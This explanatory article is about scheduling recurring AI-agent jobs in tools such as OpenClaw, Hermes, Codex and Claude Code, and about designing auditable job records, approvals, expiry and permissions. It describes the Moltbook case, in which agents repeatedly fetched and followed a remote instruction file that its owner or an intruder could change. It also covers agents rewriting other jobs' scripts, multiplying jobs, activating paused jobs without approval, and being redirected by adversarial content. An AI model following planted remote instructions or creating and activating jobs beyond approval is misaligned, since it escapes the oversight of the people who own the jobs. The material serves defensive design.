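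Running a job in a fresh session causes a problem when somebody replies to the result. Hermes doesn't add a job's message to the history of the chat that receives it, so if the developer replies "Why did you update that package?", the agent in the chat has no record of the update. Hermes adds a footer to the message to warn people about this.

Continuing sessions suit work that depends on what has already happened. Codex's thread automations wake the same conversation each time, and in May OpenAI recommended them for checking on a long-running command or continuing a review. It recommended standalone automations, which start fresh, for runs that should be independent or cover several projects.

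Along with useful context, a thread can carry influences that a reviewer can't see in the job, such as a mistaken diagnosis, a half-finished argument about naming, or text from a web page the agent read last week. Any of these could affect a later run, and compaction may have removed the instruction that would have corrected it. OpenAI advised users to write a durable prompt even for thread automations, telling Codex what to do at each wake-up, how to judge whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for input. The job then relies on the conversation only for background, since its instructions are in the prompt.

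### OpenClaw's session targets

OpenClaw lets users choose a session for each job, and the options include a compromise between fresh and continuing runs. According to OpenClaw, these options worked as follows on 7 September.

| Target | What the run starts with | Where its work goes |
|---|---|---|
| `isolated` | A fresh session | A new transcript for each run |
| `current` | A separate session, plus some recent messages from the chat where the user created the job | The final answer goes back to that chat |
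| `session:<name>` | A named session that includes earlier runs | The same named session |
| `main` | The agent's main conversation | The main conversation |

The `current` option solves the reply problem because the answer becomes part of the chat's history. However, the result then also depends on what people last discussed there. If the developer spent the afternoon in that chat planning an upgrade to the payment library, the agent may see those messages at 02:00 alongside a prompt that excludes the library.

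The meaning of `current` changed during 2026. In April it tied a job to the whole session that created it and kept context across runs. The default also changed. In April, a job that started a model turn ran in isolation unless the user chose otherwise, but by September a job created from a chat returned to that chat. The same instructions could produce different kinds of run in those two months, so setting the target explicitly is safer.

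When a user archives a session, OpenClaw disables every job bound to it. Archiving a job's own isolated session also disables that job. Restoring a session doesn't turn its jobs back on. If the user instead deletes or resets the chat where a job should post its answer, the job records a delivery failure.

### Heartbeats and why OpenClaw replaced them

In July, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described the agent's periodic wake-up, or heartbeat, as a scheduled turn in its main session that ran every 30 minutes by default. A single turn could cover the user's inbox, calendar and notifications. Because the agent had the full conversation, it could leave out an email the user had already dealt with.

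It was hard to find out later what the agent had checked during a heartbeat. At the time, OpenClaw kept a ledger of background tasks, but its comparison of 9 August lists task records as "Always created" for scheduled jobs and "Never created" for heartbeats. If the user missed a meeting, the ledger couldn't show whether the agent had looked at the calendar at 10:30 and overlooked the entry or hadn't looked at all. Even a record of the turn would not have given a result for each check when one turn included several.

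OpenClaw replaced this arrangement in stages. In v2026.8.1, it moved the heartbeat's timing into the job scheduler and its checklist from `HEARTBEAT.md` into the database. The Gateway no longer reads the file, so an operator who upgraded without running the repair tool could still open the checklist there even though no agent was following it.

OpenClaw's repair tool turns the recurring tasks in a heartbeat's notes into ordinary jobs, keeping each task's interval and the time of its last run. It creates the new jobs before removing the old list, so an interruption shouldn't lose any tasks, and running the tool again doesn't create duplicates.

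In early September, each agent that used a heartbeat had a heartbeat job in the job list, but users couldn't edit it there, and the Gateway reset it to match the configuration at every start. By 23 November, OpenClaw had made the heartbeat an ordinary job that users can change or delete, and restarts no longer overwrite their changes. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, existing heartbeats become jobs with their own schedules, policies and run history. OpenClaw has since removed the old task ledger, so records of a heartbeat's runs are now found in the job's history.

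OpenClaw's changing advice on checking an inbox every 30 minutes shows the tradeoff. In August it recommended a heartbeat, because the check could share a turn with other checks and use the conversation. In November it recommended a separate job with its own schedule and history. Separate jobs can cost more, since three half-hourly checks start 144 turns a day, while one combined heartbeat started 48. Users can still put a short checklist into a single job, but its items will share one history. The `activeHours` and `idleOnly` settings keep such a job from running during quiet hours or while the agent is busy with other work.

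Hermes still offers heartbeats that return to an existing session. They wait until the agent is idle, run after the user's messages, and combine missed wake-ups into one turn. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the prompt arrives as an ordinary user message. Someone reading the transcript later may therefore need the scheduler's records to tell whether a person typed it.

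### Matching the work to the choices

The `storefront` check needs a machine that is on at 02:00 and a record that colleagues can read, and it gains little from earlier conversations. It fits best in a job registry on the office server, with a fresh session for each run and the payment library exclusion in the prompt. If the server were often down, a cloud task or GitHub Actions would be better, as long as it could reach the repository and open a pull request without waiting for approval.

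| Work | Where to keep the job | Session | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a deployment for an hour | A running Claude Code session | The existing one | Closing the session stops the checks |
| **The nightly `storefront` check** | Hermes or OpenClaw on the office server | Fresh | Memory and workspace files can still affect the run |
| **The `backup.sh` job** | The same scheduler as the check | None, as it needs no model | After an outage, the check may start before the backup finishes |
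| A repository check with no reliable machine | A cloud task or GitHub Actions | Fresh | Access to the repository, and actions that wait for approval |
| A daily news summary | A ChatGPT task | The task's own chat | Archiving the chat pauses the task |
| Following a code review for several days | A Codex thread automation | The existing thread | The app must be running, and old text can influence each run |
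| A daily team update that builds on the last one | OpenClaw on a server | A named session | Errors can carry over from one day to the next |
| Checking an inbox every 30 minutes | An ordinary OpenClaw job | Fresh, or `current` if recent chat matters | The number of model turns per day |

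## Writing the job record

Six weeks after the developer sets up the `storefront` check, a colleague may find it in the registry and have to decide whether to keep, change or stop it. The developer may be on holiday and the chat may be gone, so the colleague has to rely on what the harness recorded about the job.

### The fields a reviewer needs

The table lists fourteen fields and the question each one answers. It compares them with the records kept by OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The OpenClaw details come from its *Manage automations* page and companion pages as they stood in October and November 2026, and the Hermes Agent details come from an example record that Nous Research published that November. Both programs may store details that their documentation leaves out.

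| Field | Question it answers | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ID | Which job is this, even after a change of name? | Yes | Yes |
| Name | What do people call it? | Yes | Yes, but two jobs can share one |
| Purpose | Why does it exist, and does anyone still need it? | Optional description | No field |
| Requester | Who asked for it? | Creator's identity and account | No field |
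| Creating agent and session | Where is the original conversation? | Partly | Only the chat, for delivery |
| Exact payload | What will run? | Prompt or command in full | Prompt in full, scripts and skills by name |
| Schedule with time zone | When should it run, and by whose clock? | Yes, but the zone is optional | Yes, but the zone is optional |
| Next run | When will it run next? | Yes | Yes |
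| Expiry | When does it end? | No date for recurring jobs | A number of runs, but no date |
| Allowed tools | What is the most it could do? | Yes, for new jobs that can run tools | Optional |
| Credentials used | Whose access does it use? | Partly | Not in the job record |
| Delivery target | Who gets the result? | Yes | Yes |
| State with reason | Is it live, and if not, why not? | On or off, with no documented reason | State, with a reason if created paused |
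| Edit history | Who changed what? | A log of some requests | No field |

The most serious gap in Hermes's job records is that the documented fields don't show whether a person or an agent requested a job. If an operator allows scheduled agents to create further jobs, Hermes stores them in the same file as all other jobs, with no special ownership.

A missing creator is hard to add later. OpenClaw's repair tool can add the creator account to an older job, but only if the stored identity proves whose account it was. The tool doesn't infer the owner from the delivery settings or the current requester. It is safer to record the requester when the job is created. Agent-Native's *Recurring Jobs* describes a `createdBy` field that the software fills in automatically. The harness should take this value from the authenticated account, because a model could only copy a name from the conversation.

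The ID has to stay the same when people edit the job. If two Hermes jobs share a name, Hermes prints the matching IDs instead of running a command that uses the name. Deleting and recreating a job gives it a new ID, so the new record should identify the job it replaces.

A job's explicit tool list may still allow every tool. When an authenticated operator creates an OpenClaw job without choosing tools, OpenClaw stores `*`, which means no restriction. If a Hermes job has no list of its own, its tools depend on the profile's settings when it fires, so a later change to those settings can give an old job new tools.

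The record should name the account or token a job uses but leave out the secret itself. OpenClaw lets operators pass environment variables to a command as `KEY=VALUE` pairs, and a password passed that way would probably end up in the stored job.

Neither product's documentation describes a change history with old and new values. OpenClaw logs the method, run and outcome of each administrative request. A Go type on pkg.go.dev that mirrors OpenClaw's older job file has a field for the time of the last update, but that field doesn't show what changed.

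OpenClaw users could once keep a full history of their job definitions in git, the version-control system. As of May, OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* described one file for job definitions and another for changing values such as the next run time, and advised git users to track only the definitions file. OpenClaw later replaced these files with a database, but a team can still export each definition with `openclaw automations get` and commit the result.

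The separation is still useful for approvals. An approval should refer to a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. The hash should cover only the parts of the record that people decide, such as the payload, schedule, tools and delivery target. A hash of the whole record would change every night because the next run time does.

### The two jobs as JSON

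The records below use a proposed format that neither product would accept as it stands. The identifiers and hashes are invented. This is the dependency check:

```json
{
  "id": "job-3f9a12",
  "name": "storefront dependency check",
  "purpose": "Find outdated or unsafe packages before the next release",
  "requested_by": "developer@example.com",
  "request": "Check storefront's dependencies at 02:00 every night and open a pull request if any need updating. Leave the payment library alone until finance finishes its audit on the 20th.",
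  "created_at": "2027-01-04T17:42:00+01:00",
  "created_by": {
    "agent": "office-agent",
    "session": "session-88",
    "message": "message-214"
  },
  "payload": {
    "kind": "prompt",
    "text": "Check the dependencies of the repository in /srv/storefront. If any need updating, make the changes on a new branch, run the tests and open one pull request. Do not change the package payments-core. If the tests fail, open the pull request as a draft and list the failures. Do not edit the tests. If nothing needs updating, report that.",
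    "working_directory": "/srv/storefront",
    "files": [
      {
        "path": "/srv/storefront/AGENTS.md",
        "sha256": "b25f08d9471ca36e90fd5b82ce17643a5d80e9f1263bc74ef8a109d57462be03",
        "if_changed": "run and flag"
      }
    ]
  },
  "schedule": {
    "kind": "cron",
    "expression": "0 2 * * *",
    "timezone": "Europe/Berlin"
  },
  "next_run_at": "2027-01-05T02:00:00+01:00",
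  "expires_at": "2027-04-04T18:00:00+02:00",
  "review": {
    "at": "2027-01-20",
    "question": "Has finance finished its audit? If so, remove the payments-core exclusion."
  },
  "allowed_tools": ["read_file", "edit_file", "run_tests", "open_pull_request"],
  "credentials": ["github:storefront-bot"],
  "delivery": { "channel": "telegram", "to": "developer" },
  "state": {
    "status": "active",
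    "reason": "Developer confirmed the run times",
    "since": "2027-01-04T17:49:00+01:00"
  },
  "history": [
    {
      "at": "2027-01-04T17:42:00+01:00",
      "by": "office-agent",
      "change": "created"
    },
    {
      "at": "2027-01-04T17:49:00+01:00",
      "by": "developer@example.com",
      "change": "schedule.timezone",
      "old": "UTC",
      "new": "Europe/Berlin"
    }
  ]
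}
```

The record keeps both the request and the prompt, so a reviewer can compare them. The developer wrote "the payment library" and the agent turned that into `payments-core`. If the repository has a second payment package and the agent chose the wrong one, the reviewer can catch the mistake. The audit date is in a review field, not in the prompt, because an agent told to wait until the 20th might lift the exclusion on that day even if finance was running late.

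The backup job needs no model, so its record describes a process:

```json
{
  "id": "job-7e03b6",
  "name": "storefront backup",
  "purpose": "Copy the repository before the dependency check starts",
  "requested_by": "developer@example.com",
  "request": "Run backup.sh at 01:30 so we have a copy before the check.",
  "created_at": "2027-01-04T17:44:00+01:00",
  "created_by": {
    "agent": "office-agent",
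    "session": "session-88",
    "message": "message-219"
  },
  "payload": {
    "kind": "command",
    "argv": ["/bin/sh", "/srv/ops/backup.sh", "/srv/storefront", "/mnt/backup/storefront"],
    "working_directory": "/srv/ops",
    "environment": { "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin" },
    "run_as": "backup",
    "timeout_seconds": 1200,
    "files": [
      {
        "path": "/srv/ops/backup.sh",
        "sha256": "7c1e94b05fa83d26e90b47c138d6f25a04be9173ac5d60f82b97e3d461fc0a85",
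        "approved_copy": "/var/lib/jobs/approved/job-7e03b6/backup.sh",
        "if_changed": "do not run"
      }
    ]
  },
  "schedule": {
    "kind": "cron",
    "expression": "30 1 * * *",
    "timezone": "Europe/Berlin"
  },
  "next_run_at": "2027-01-05T01:30:00+01:00",
  "expires_at": null,
  "review": {
    "at": "2027-04-04",
    "question": "Do we still need this backup if the dependency check has ended?"
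  },
  "allowed_tools": [],
  "credentials": [],
  "delivery": { "channel": "telegram", "to": "developer", "when": "failure" },
  "state": {
    "status": "active",
    "reason": "Developer read the script",
    "since": "2027-01-04T17:50:00+01:00"
  },
  "history": [
    {
      "at": "2027-01-04T17:44:00+01:00",
      "by": "office-agent",
      "change": "created"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `argv` list holds the program and each of its arguments separately. OpenClaw can store a command this way, but its ordinary `--command` option wraps the text in `sh -lc`. The `-l` makes the shell read its profile files first, so editing one could change what the command does.

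This job can do harm even with an empty tool list, because a shell command doesn't use the agent's tools. OpenClaw's tool rules and approval prompts don't apply to command payloads. The `run_as` field matters more here, because that system account's permissions limit what the script can access. The time limit of 1,200 seconds stops the backup by 01:50 if it starts on time.

### Payloads that point to other files

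If a job record holds only the path to a script, such as `backup.sh`, a reader can't tell from the record whether the script was edited later. All script jobs in Nous Research's Hermes refer to their scripts this way. Each script must be a file in Hermes's scripts folder, and Hermes rejects a command typed in place of a file. Its health check reports a missing script, but the documented checks don't compare a script's contents with an earlier version.

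Agents can change these files too. The Hermes agent, for example, writes such scripts with its ordinary file-writing tool. A scheduled agent with access to the same folder could rewrite another job's script without changing that job's record. In the running example, `backup.sh` is in `/srv/ops`, outside the repository that the dependency check edits every night.

Prompts can also depend on other files. In Claude Code, a user can replace the built-in maintenance prompt for a bare `/loop` with instructions in a file called `loop.md`. Claude Code applies edits to the file from the next iteration, so someone who approved the loop at 10:00 may have approved different instructions from the ones it follows at 11:00. Deleting the file doesn't stop the loop. Claude Code looks in two locations for a `loop.md` and returns to the maintenance prompt if it finds none. It also cuts off anything beyond 25,000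 bytes, so a restriction at the end of a longer file might never reach the model.

Hermes adds the text of any attached skills, which are reusable instruction files, to the job's prompt. If the job has a working directory, Hermes also loads project files such as `AGENTS.md` from it. These files can bring in text that Hermes would reject in the prompt. When someone creates or updates a job, Hermes scans the prompt and blocks `curl` commands that send a secret in an authorisation header. It scans attached skills less strictly because some bundled GitHub skills contain examples of such commands.

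The riskiest pointers lead to a website that somebody else controls. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described a social network for AI agents that spread this way. A user sent their OpenClaw agent a link to Moltbook's installation instructions. The agent was then to add an entry to its heartbeat checklist, `HEARTBEAT.md`, so that whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it would download `heartbeat.md` from Moltbook's site and follow it.

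Installation also saved a copy of `heartbeat.md` on the user's machine. But the recurring entry made the agent fetch the file from the website again each time, so its instructions could differ from the copy the user had read. Willison warned that the site's owner, or someone who broke into the site, could change the instructions for every agent that followed them. Moltbook's homepage listed 32,912 agents at the time. He reported no such attack. OpenClaw has since stopped reading `HEARTBEAT.md`, but anyone can put the same instruction in an ordinary job.

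The hash has to cover the file that contains the instructions. A hash of the local entry wouldn't have helped, because the remote file could change while the entry stayed the same. Suppose the developer approves `backup.sh` on 4 January and a colleague edits it on 9 January. Before the next run, the harness computes the script's hash, finds that it no longer matches, and doesn't start the script. The harness also needs the approved text, because the hash can't show what the colleague changed. It can then display the two versions side by side, so a reviewer can see, for example, a new option that deletes old backups.

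An operator can add a basic version of this check to an OpenClaw command today, with the approved hash in place of `APPROVED_HASH`:

```sh
cd /srv/ops && echo "APPROVED_HASH  backup.sh" | sha256sum --check --status && sh backup.sh /srv/storefront /mnt/backup/storefront
```

If the file has changed, the command ends with an error code and the backup doesn't start. OpenClaw records the run as an error and can send an alert. Someone could still change the file between the check and the run. Running the approved copy instead would close that gap, and edits to the original would have no effect until someone approved them. Neither method covers other programs the script calls.

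Developers may edit `AGENTS.md` several times a week, and if the job stopped at every change, they would soon approve changes without reading them. The example record therefore lets the check run when that file changes, but flags the change and uses the tool list to limit the damage. The job should stop when a remote instruction file changes, because nobody on the team controls that file.

Some inputs have to change between runs. A dependency check needs the latest release notes, and a Hermes job can take the most recent output of another job as input. Nobody can approve that text in advance, so the record should include its source. If the text contains instructions, the model may follow them, and hashing the prompt does not prevent this.

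Delivery targets can be pointers too. Hermes's `all` option sends results to every messaging platform that has a home channel when the job fires, including any the user connected after creating the job. Reviewers should check the resolved destination, which OpenClaw's `show` command displays.

### A schedule that fires on the wrong days

Suppose someone wants a report at 09:00 on the 15th, but only if the 15th is a Monday, and the agent writes `0 9 15 * 1`. The 15th of January 2027 is a Friday, so the report shouldn't run that month. But cron fires when either day field matches, so the job runs on these dates:

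- Monday 4 January
- Monday 11 January
- Friday 15 January
- Monday 18 January
- Monday 25 January

In 2027, the expression fires 61 times, on 52 Mondays and on the nine 15ths that fall on other days. The person wanted three runs, in February, March and November.

Before saving a job, the scheduler should calculate the run times with the same code that will start the job, and display them. Asking the agent to explain the schedule might not reveal a mistake, because a model that misread the rule when writing the expression may misread it again when describing it.

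Showing only the next run time isn't enough to reveal the error. Claude Code prints the next run under the tool call that creates a task. If someone created this job on 9 February 2027, the next run would be Monday 15 February, as they intended. The mistake would first appear in the second run, on Monday 22 February. A list of the next five run times would include that date, and would also show someone expecting a monthly job that it runs nearly every week.

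Users can also spot other misreadings from the list. In OpenClaw, a schedule of `20m` means once, in twenty minutes. According to Nous Research's technical notes of 1 November, `30m` in Hermes also means a single run. According to the Hermes user guide, a bare duration repeats, and a single run is written `in 30m`. With five run times on the screen, the user doesn't need to know which description is current.

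OpenClaw recommends putting a plus sign before the weekday to require both conditions, as in `0 9 15 * +1`. The plus sign comes from the library OpenClaw uses to read cron expressions, so it may not work elsewhere. A more portable method is to schedule one condition and check the other when the job starts. Scheduling the job for the 15th and checking that it is Monday takes 12 starts a year, while scheduling it for every Monday and checking the date takes 52. In a shell script, the Monday check could be `[ "$(date +%u)" = 1 ] || exit 0`. The script exits with code 0 because any other code would make a correctly skipped run look like a failure.

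### Time-zone errors

OpenClaw uses different default time zones for cron and one-shot jobs, so two jobs meant for the same time can run at different times. On a server set to Berlin time, the cron expression `0 16 * * *` fires at 16:00 in Berlin, but a one-shot job set for `2027-02-01T16:00:00` fires at 17:00. In summer the gap would be two hours.

The record should hold a named time zone, such as `Europe/Berlin`, because a fixed offset doesn't adjust when the clocks change. GitHub's *Schedule Syntax*, for its agent workflows, accepts times such as `3pm utc-5` and converts them to UTC. A job set for that time runs at 15:00 in New York in winter but at 16:00 in summer.

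Even if the record names a time zone, a job's local time can shift for people in other zones. Nous Research gives the example of a Hermes job set for 09:00 in New York. It normally reaches a user in London at 14:00, but for a week in autumn it arrives at 13:00, because British clocks go back before American ones. It will also arrive at 13:00 from 14 to 28 March 2027.

The `storefront` check is scheduled for 02:00 Berlin time. That time doesn't exist on 28 March 2027, when clocks move forward from 02:00 to 03:00, and it happens twice on 31 October. A scheduler needs a rule for whether to skip, move or repeat such a run, and a preview made in January won't show the effect of that rule unless it includes the nights when the clocks change. Moving the check to 03:30 would avoid the problem.

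Every part of the scheduler also has to use the stored zone. Nous Research warns in its developer notes that if one piece of code reads the schedule in a different zone, a job can run several times in a burst or miss its slot. One of Hermes's repair routines would have stopped jobs with their own zone from ever running, so Hermes skips the routine for those jobs. For the same reason, the stored next run time should include its UTC offset, such as the `+01:00` in the examples, and the harness should recalculate that time whenever someone edits the schedule.

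### When a job should end

Recurring tasks in a Claude Code session expire seven days after creation, run one last time and delete themselves. Anthropic says the expiry is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. A user who needs more time can cancel the task and recreate it before it expires.

The limit applies to time, not the amount of work. A task that runs every ten minutes can still start about 1,000 turns in a week, more than a nightly job starts in two years.

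In Hermes, recurring jobs run until somebody removes them, unless the user sets a number of runs. OpenClaw's documentation describes no end date for recurring jobs. A one-shot job in OpenClaw deletes itself after it succeeds. An agent may also remove a scheduled job, but this relies on the model detecting that the job is no longer needed.

An end date is easier for a reviewer to check than a run count, which can let a job continue longer than people expect. If the dependency check had a limit of 90 runs and the office server was off for a month, Hermes would make up at most one of the missed runs, and the job would continue for about a month past the date the developer intended. Manual test runs don't count toward the limit either.

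A job that people rely on can expire without anyone noticing. If the backup had Claude Code's seven-day limit, the team might discover in the third week that it had no recent copy. The backup record therefore has a review date instead of an expiry date, and on that date the harness should ask the developer whether to keep the job. The dependency check expires after 90 days, since a missed update usually does less harm than an unattended agent that edits code for years. The harness should still warn the developer a few days before it expires.

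When a job expires, its record should stay in the registry with the state `expired`. A Claude Code task deletes itself, and a Hermes job that an agent removes while the job is running loses its record and its folder of saved outputs. In either case, someone who noticed in April that the pull requests had stopped would have no record of why.

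## Deciding who may create, change and own a job

The record for the `storefront` check includes the developer who asked for it, the agent that created it and the GitHub account it uses. The harness must still set what each of them may do. Scheduling involves three permissions, which are safer to grant separately.

| Permission | What it allows | Who could hold it for the dependency check |
|---|---|---|
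| Propose | Write a job record for someone to consider | The office agent, or a colleague who uses it |
| Activate | Let the scheduler start the job | The developer |
| Act | Use tools, files and accounts when the job fires | The account `storefront-bot`, with the job's four tools |

An agent with an ordinary scheduling tool often holds both of the first two. According to Anthropic, when a user gives Claude Code's `/loop` an interval, Claude schedules the job and then confirms its ID and how often it will run. In Codex, as OpenAI described it on 26 May, skills could also create or update automations. A skill for looking after a pull request could set up a recurring job that checks for review comments and fixes the problems reviewers raise. Someone who starts such a skill may get a job they never explicitly requested.

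Editing a job needs as much control as activating one, because a new prompt can turn an approved job into a different one. Hermes lets its agent edit jobs from a chat but reserves some settings for the user, such as which model a job uses. In OpenClaw, an administrator can ask the agent to change anyone's job. As of October, OpenClaw kept the original creator on the record after such a change, and the job's later runs didn't gain the administrator's authority.

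### Why one approval doesn't cover later runs

Suppose the agent updates a package during a chat, shows the developer the changes and asks whether to open a pull request. The developer reads the changes before agreeing. In the nightly job, the agent will make that decision itself about 90 times before the job expires, each time for changes nobody has seen yet.

Under a strict standard in lecture slides from UT Austin, each approval covers one exact action and expires after a short time. The system stores a hash of the intended action, the approver's identity and a single-use number. It rejects the approval if the action changes or the number has already been used. Approving Monday's pull request would therefore not authorize any action on Tuesday.

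Applying that standard to every action of a nightly job would require someone to stay awake to answer questions. For a recurring job, people can instead approve limits: the prompt, tools, account, schedule and end date. The harness can then ask about actions outside those limits or refuse them.

As of September, before a scheduled agent could run a shell command that needed approval, OpenClaw sent the user a request and the run waited. Choosing "Always allow" created a separate standing grant for later runs of that job, which the user could list and revoke. This lets users distinguish a one-time approval from a lasting one. Requests work less well at night because, by October, OpenClaw stopped most such runs after 60 minutes unless the job set its own limit. A request sent at 02:10 would probably go unanswered before the run stopped.

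In May, Codex automations ran without asking for approval if the organisation's policy allowed it. The sandbox restricted what they could reach. In read-only mode, a tool call that tried to change a file failed. With full access, Codex could change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI described as an elevated risk.

Claude Code's cloud jobs, called routines, also ran without approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* as of 2 June. A new routine included all of the user's connectors (links to services such as Slack), and users had to remove any it didn't need. Claude could use every tool in the remaining connectors, including those that write data. For a job like this, the creation form is a person's last chance to refuse anything in advance, so the connector list deserves as much attention as the prompt.

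Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, which was in public beta on 2 December, treats scheduled work more cautiously. A user can save an approval that lets Claude use their personal connectors for future requests, but it covers only requests that user makes. Routines in the channel never use anyone's personal connectors.

### Notice, confirmation or a paused start

The lightest form of approval is to activate the job immediately and tell the user. Claude Code's `/loop` does this. This approach suits a check that will end within hours in a session the user is already watching. But the user has to read the notice before the first run, and a job due in one minute leaves little time for that.

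A harness can also wait for someone to confirm the job. OpenClaw's restatement in plain words helps catch a wrong time or a misunderstood task, but a single sentence can't show everything that matters. "Every night at 02:00, I check the dependencies and open a pull request" leaves out the payment library, the GitHub account and the tool list. The confirmation screen should show the sentence first and the exact record below it. A later change to the approved settings should require a new confirmation.

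People also judge a job better after seeing its output. In May, OpenAI advised Codex users to test a prompt in an ordinary thread before scheduling it, then review the first few scheduled runs. OpenClaw gives scheduling priority to work that the agent has already done several times at the user's request. It removes a new job if the test run after creation fails. This test run has real effects. For the dependency check, it might open a pull request at 17:45, which does little harm, but a test of a job that emails customers would send the emails.

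The most cautious option is to save the job in a paused state. Creating an active job and pausing it a moment later isn't safe enough, because the scheduler might find the job due in between. Hermes avoids this with a flag on the command that creates the job:

```sh
hermes cron create "0 2 * * *" "Check the dependencies in /srv/storefront" \
  --paused --paused-reason "Developer to check the tool list"
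```

Nous Research explains that Hermes stores `enabled: false`, `state: paused` and `next_run_at: null` in its first write to the jobs file, along with the time and reason for the pause. Hermes holds a lock during the write and registers no trigger, so the scheduler never reads an active version of the job. When someone resumes the job, Hermes calculates its next future run.

Pausing stops only automatic runs. An operator can still use "Run now", which can resume the job and run it. Nous Research warns that pausing is "not a security boundary against an operator who can run jobs". The agent's scheduling tool also has resume and run actions, so an agent could create a paused job and then activate it by mistake or because it misread a message as approval. A team that wants a person to approve every job has to prevent the agent from using those two actions.

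Once the user confirms a job, OpenClaw creates it already enabled. The stated reason is that a disabled job waiting for an answer is easy to lose, because it doesn't appear in the default list, never runs and never triggers a failure alert. An enabled job that fails triggers a notification, and OpenClaw eventually disables it and records why.

This is a fair objection to leaving proposals paused indefinitely. It applies to Hermes too, because its health check, `hermes cron doctor`, covers only active jobs. But a harness could list paused proposals separately, remind the reviewer after a day and withdraw them after a week. OpenClaw's method also assumes that the person who can approve the job is in the chat. If a security colleague has to approve the developer's proposed check the next morning, the proposal has to be stored overnight, and a paused record is a sensible place for it. The extra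 wait is justified for jobs that change files, spend money or send messages to other people, but for a private reminder it mostly adds a delay.

### Jobs that create jobs

A scheduled run with access to the scheduling tool could create more jobs. If the dependency check added another nightly copy of itself each night, and every copy did the same, one job would become 1,024 after ten nights. Hermes disables its scheduling tool inside scheduled runs by default to prevent such loops.

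Even one extra job can be a problem, because the developer approved the dependency check but not the jobs it might create, and may never have seen their prompts. If one of those jobs creates another, the new job is even less connected to what the developer requested.

Letting agents schedule their own work can also be useful. Suppose the check opens a pull request at 02:10 and GitHub needs 40 minutes to test it. If the agent could schedule a single follow-up for 02:50, it could read the results and fix a simple failure before the developer arrives. Otherwise, the agent would have to keep its session open, or the developer would need another job that checks for pull requests all night, even on nights when there are none. Nous Research also suggests letting jobs adjust how often they run, and using one job as a "cron librarian" that updates or removes outdated jobs.

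*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, is built around this kind of freedom. Its agent can schedule its own work sessions, follow-up reminders and recurring research, and users receive notifications when jobs start, finish or fail. By default, the agent may start up to 20 autonomous cycles and use up to 500,000 tokens an hour. Once it reaches either limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the hourly window has passed. These limits would stop the runaway copies from becoming very expensive, but they still allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day, and they don't restrict what each job does.

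Hermes users can let scheduled agents create jobs by setting `allow_agent_scheduling: true`. Hermes replaces a new job's delivery target of "origin" with the creating job's actual destination, so results don't go to a temporary session that has already closed. The new jobs join the others in one user-owned table, which makes them easier for the user to find, edit or remove. But the setting gives a scheduled agent the same control over the table as an agent in a chat, so it could delete an unrelated job, such as a backup. Nous Research recommends prompts that tell the agent to list existing jobs and update them where possible, because a prompt that creates new jobs will add more on every run.

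OpenClaw gives scheduled runs much less control. As of October, an isolated run with the self-cleanup permission could see the scheduler's status, its own job and that job's history, and could remove only its own job. In May, OpenClaw had described only permission to read the scheduler's status and the job's own entry. With the October permission, an agent running the dependency check could remove that job by mistake, but it couldn't change or remove the backup job.

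Some jobs need to change only the time of their next run. In September, OpenClaw's script jobs could propose a time, such as 15 minutes later, and the scheduler kept it within the job's limits. This lets a job adjust its timing without letting it create other jobs.

For the pull request follow-up, a harness could allow each run to create one child job that fires once. The child should carry the parent's ID, have no tools the parent lacks and be unable to schedule anything itself. If the developer cancels the parent, the harness should cancel the child too. The harness should send any recurring job back to the developer as a paused proposal.

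### Whose access a run uses

In Claude Code's cloud service, a routine belongs to one person's account and uses that person's connected services. Its commits carry their GitHub name, and its Slack messages come from their Slack account. A colleague who sees a pull request under that person's name may not realise that a routine opened it, although the branch name starts with `claude/` by default.

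Archestra, another platform for running agents, also runs each task with the permissions of the user who created it. As of June, Archestra's *Scheduled Tasks* described a separate administrator permission to view and manage everyone's tasks. An administrator could continue the conversation from someone else's run only by copying it into a new chat, which used the administrator's own permissions rather than the task creator's.

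The alternative is a shared account. Routines in a Claude Tag channel use connectors that an administrator attached to the channel, so they don't depend on one employee's login. But the shared account may have access to documents that the person asking can't open. The account `storefront-bot` has the same weakness if it can write to every repository in the company.

Whichever account the team chooses, the job record should set the most a run can access, and current permissions should still apply. If the developer loses access to a repository in February, a job approved in January should lose it too. OpenClaw applies this rule to a job's access setting, so the current role, account and other grants still count when the job runs. In September, it applied a similar rule to Codex apps. A run could use only the apps that both the stored job and the current policy allowed, and if the account had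 changed, the run failed without trying other credentials.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that when a user resumed an agent's session, the harness restored its scheduled jobs but not its permission mode. A job approved under one set of rules could therefore run under another. Storing a job's approved permissions with it would prevent this, as long as the harness checks them at every run.

Even with correct account permissions, an agent may do something the developer didn't ask for. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) considers agents on supercomputers after adversarial content has redirected them. Security tools that check accounts may miss this because the credentials are valid and the commands are permitted. The paper argues for checking an agent's behaviour against its delegated task. It proposes a benchmark for this but doesn't yet report results.

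The same gap exists in the `storefront` example. GitHub may allow `storefront-bot` to change `payments-core`, and the job's `edit_file` tool works on any file. Only the prompt forbids the change. A check could enforce the rule by rejecting any pull request from this job that changes the package.

### When the owner leaves

If the developer leaves the company, the dependency check could keep running because `storefront-bot` still works, and its messages would go to the former employee's Telegram account. If the job had used the developer's own GitHub token, whether it kept working would depend on whether anybody revoked that token.

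tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes how quietly such jobs can fail. In its invented scenario, a user asks for a weekly reminder about an integration and later changes teams. Six months on, the job still fires with an expired key and posts to an archived Slack channel. It logs errors, but nobody is responsible for reading them. The post also argues that asking users when a job should end won't help much, since many will say to leave it running. That is a good reason to set an expiry or review date by default.

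The post's figure that 91% of former employees' tokens remain active comes from a security company, Entro Security (2025), whose report says that these tokens "are never revoked". Entro had already announced the figure in a press release on 16 September 2024 (CyberNewsWire, 2024). The figure covers access tokens, so it doesn't measure how many scheduled agent jobs have lost their owners.

Regular checks appear to be uncommon. A newer survey, also from a security company, found that 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities (Sophos, *State of Identity Security Report 2026*, 2026). One explanation, from Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About*, is that developers create these identities for scripts and pipelines, and few of the identities go through a formal process when their creator leaves.

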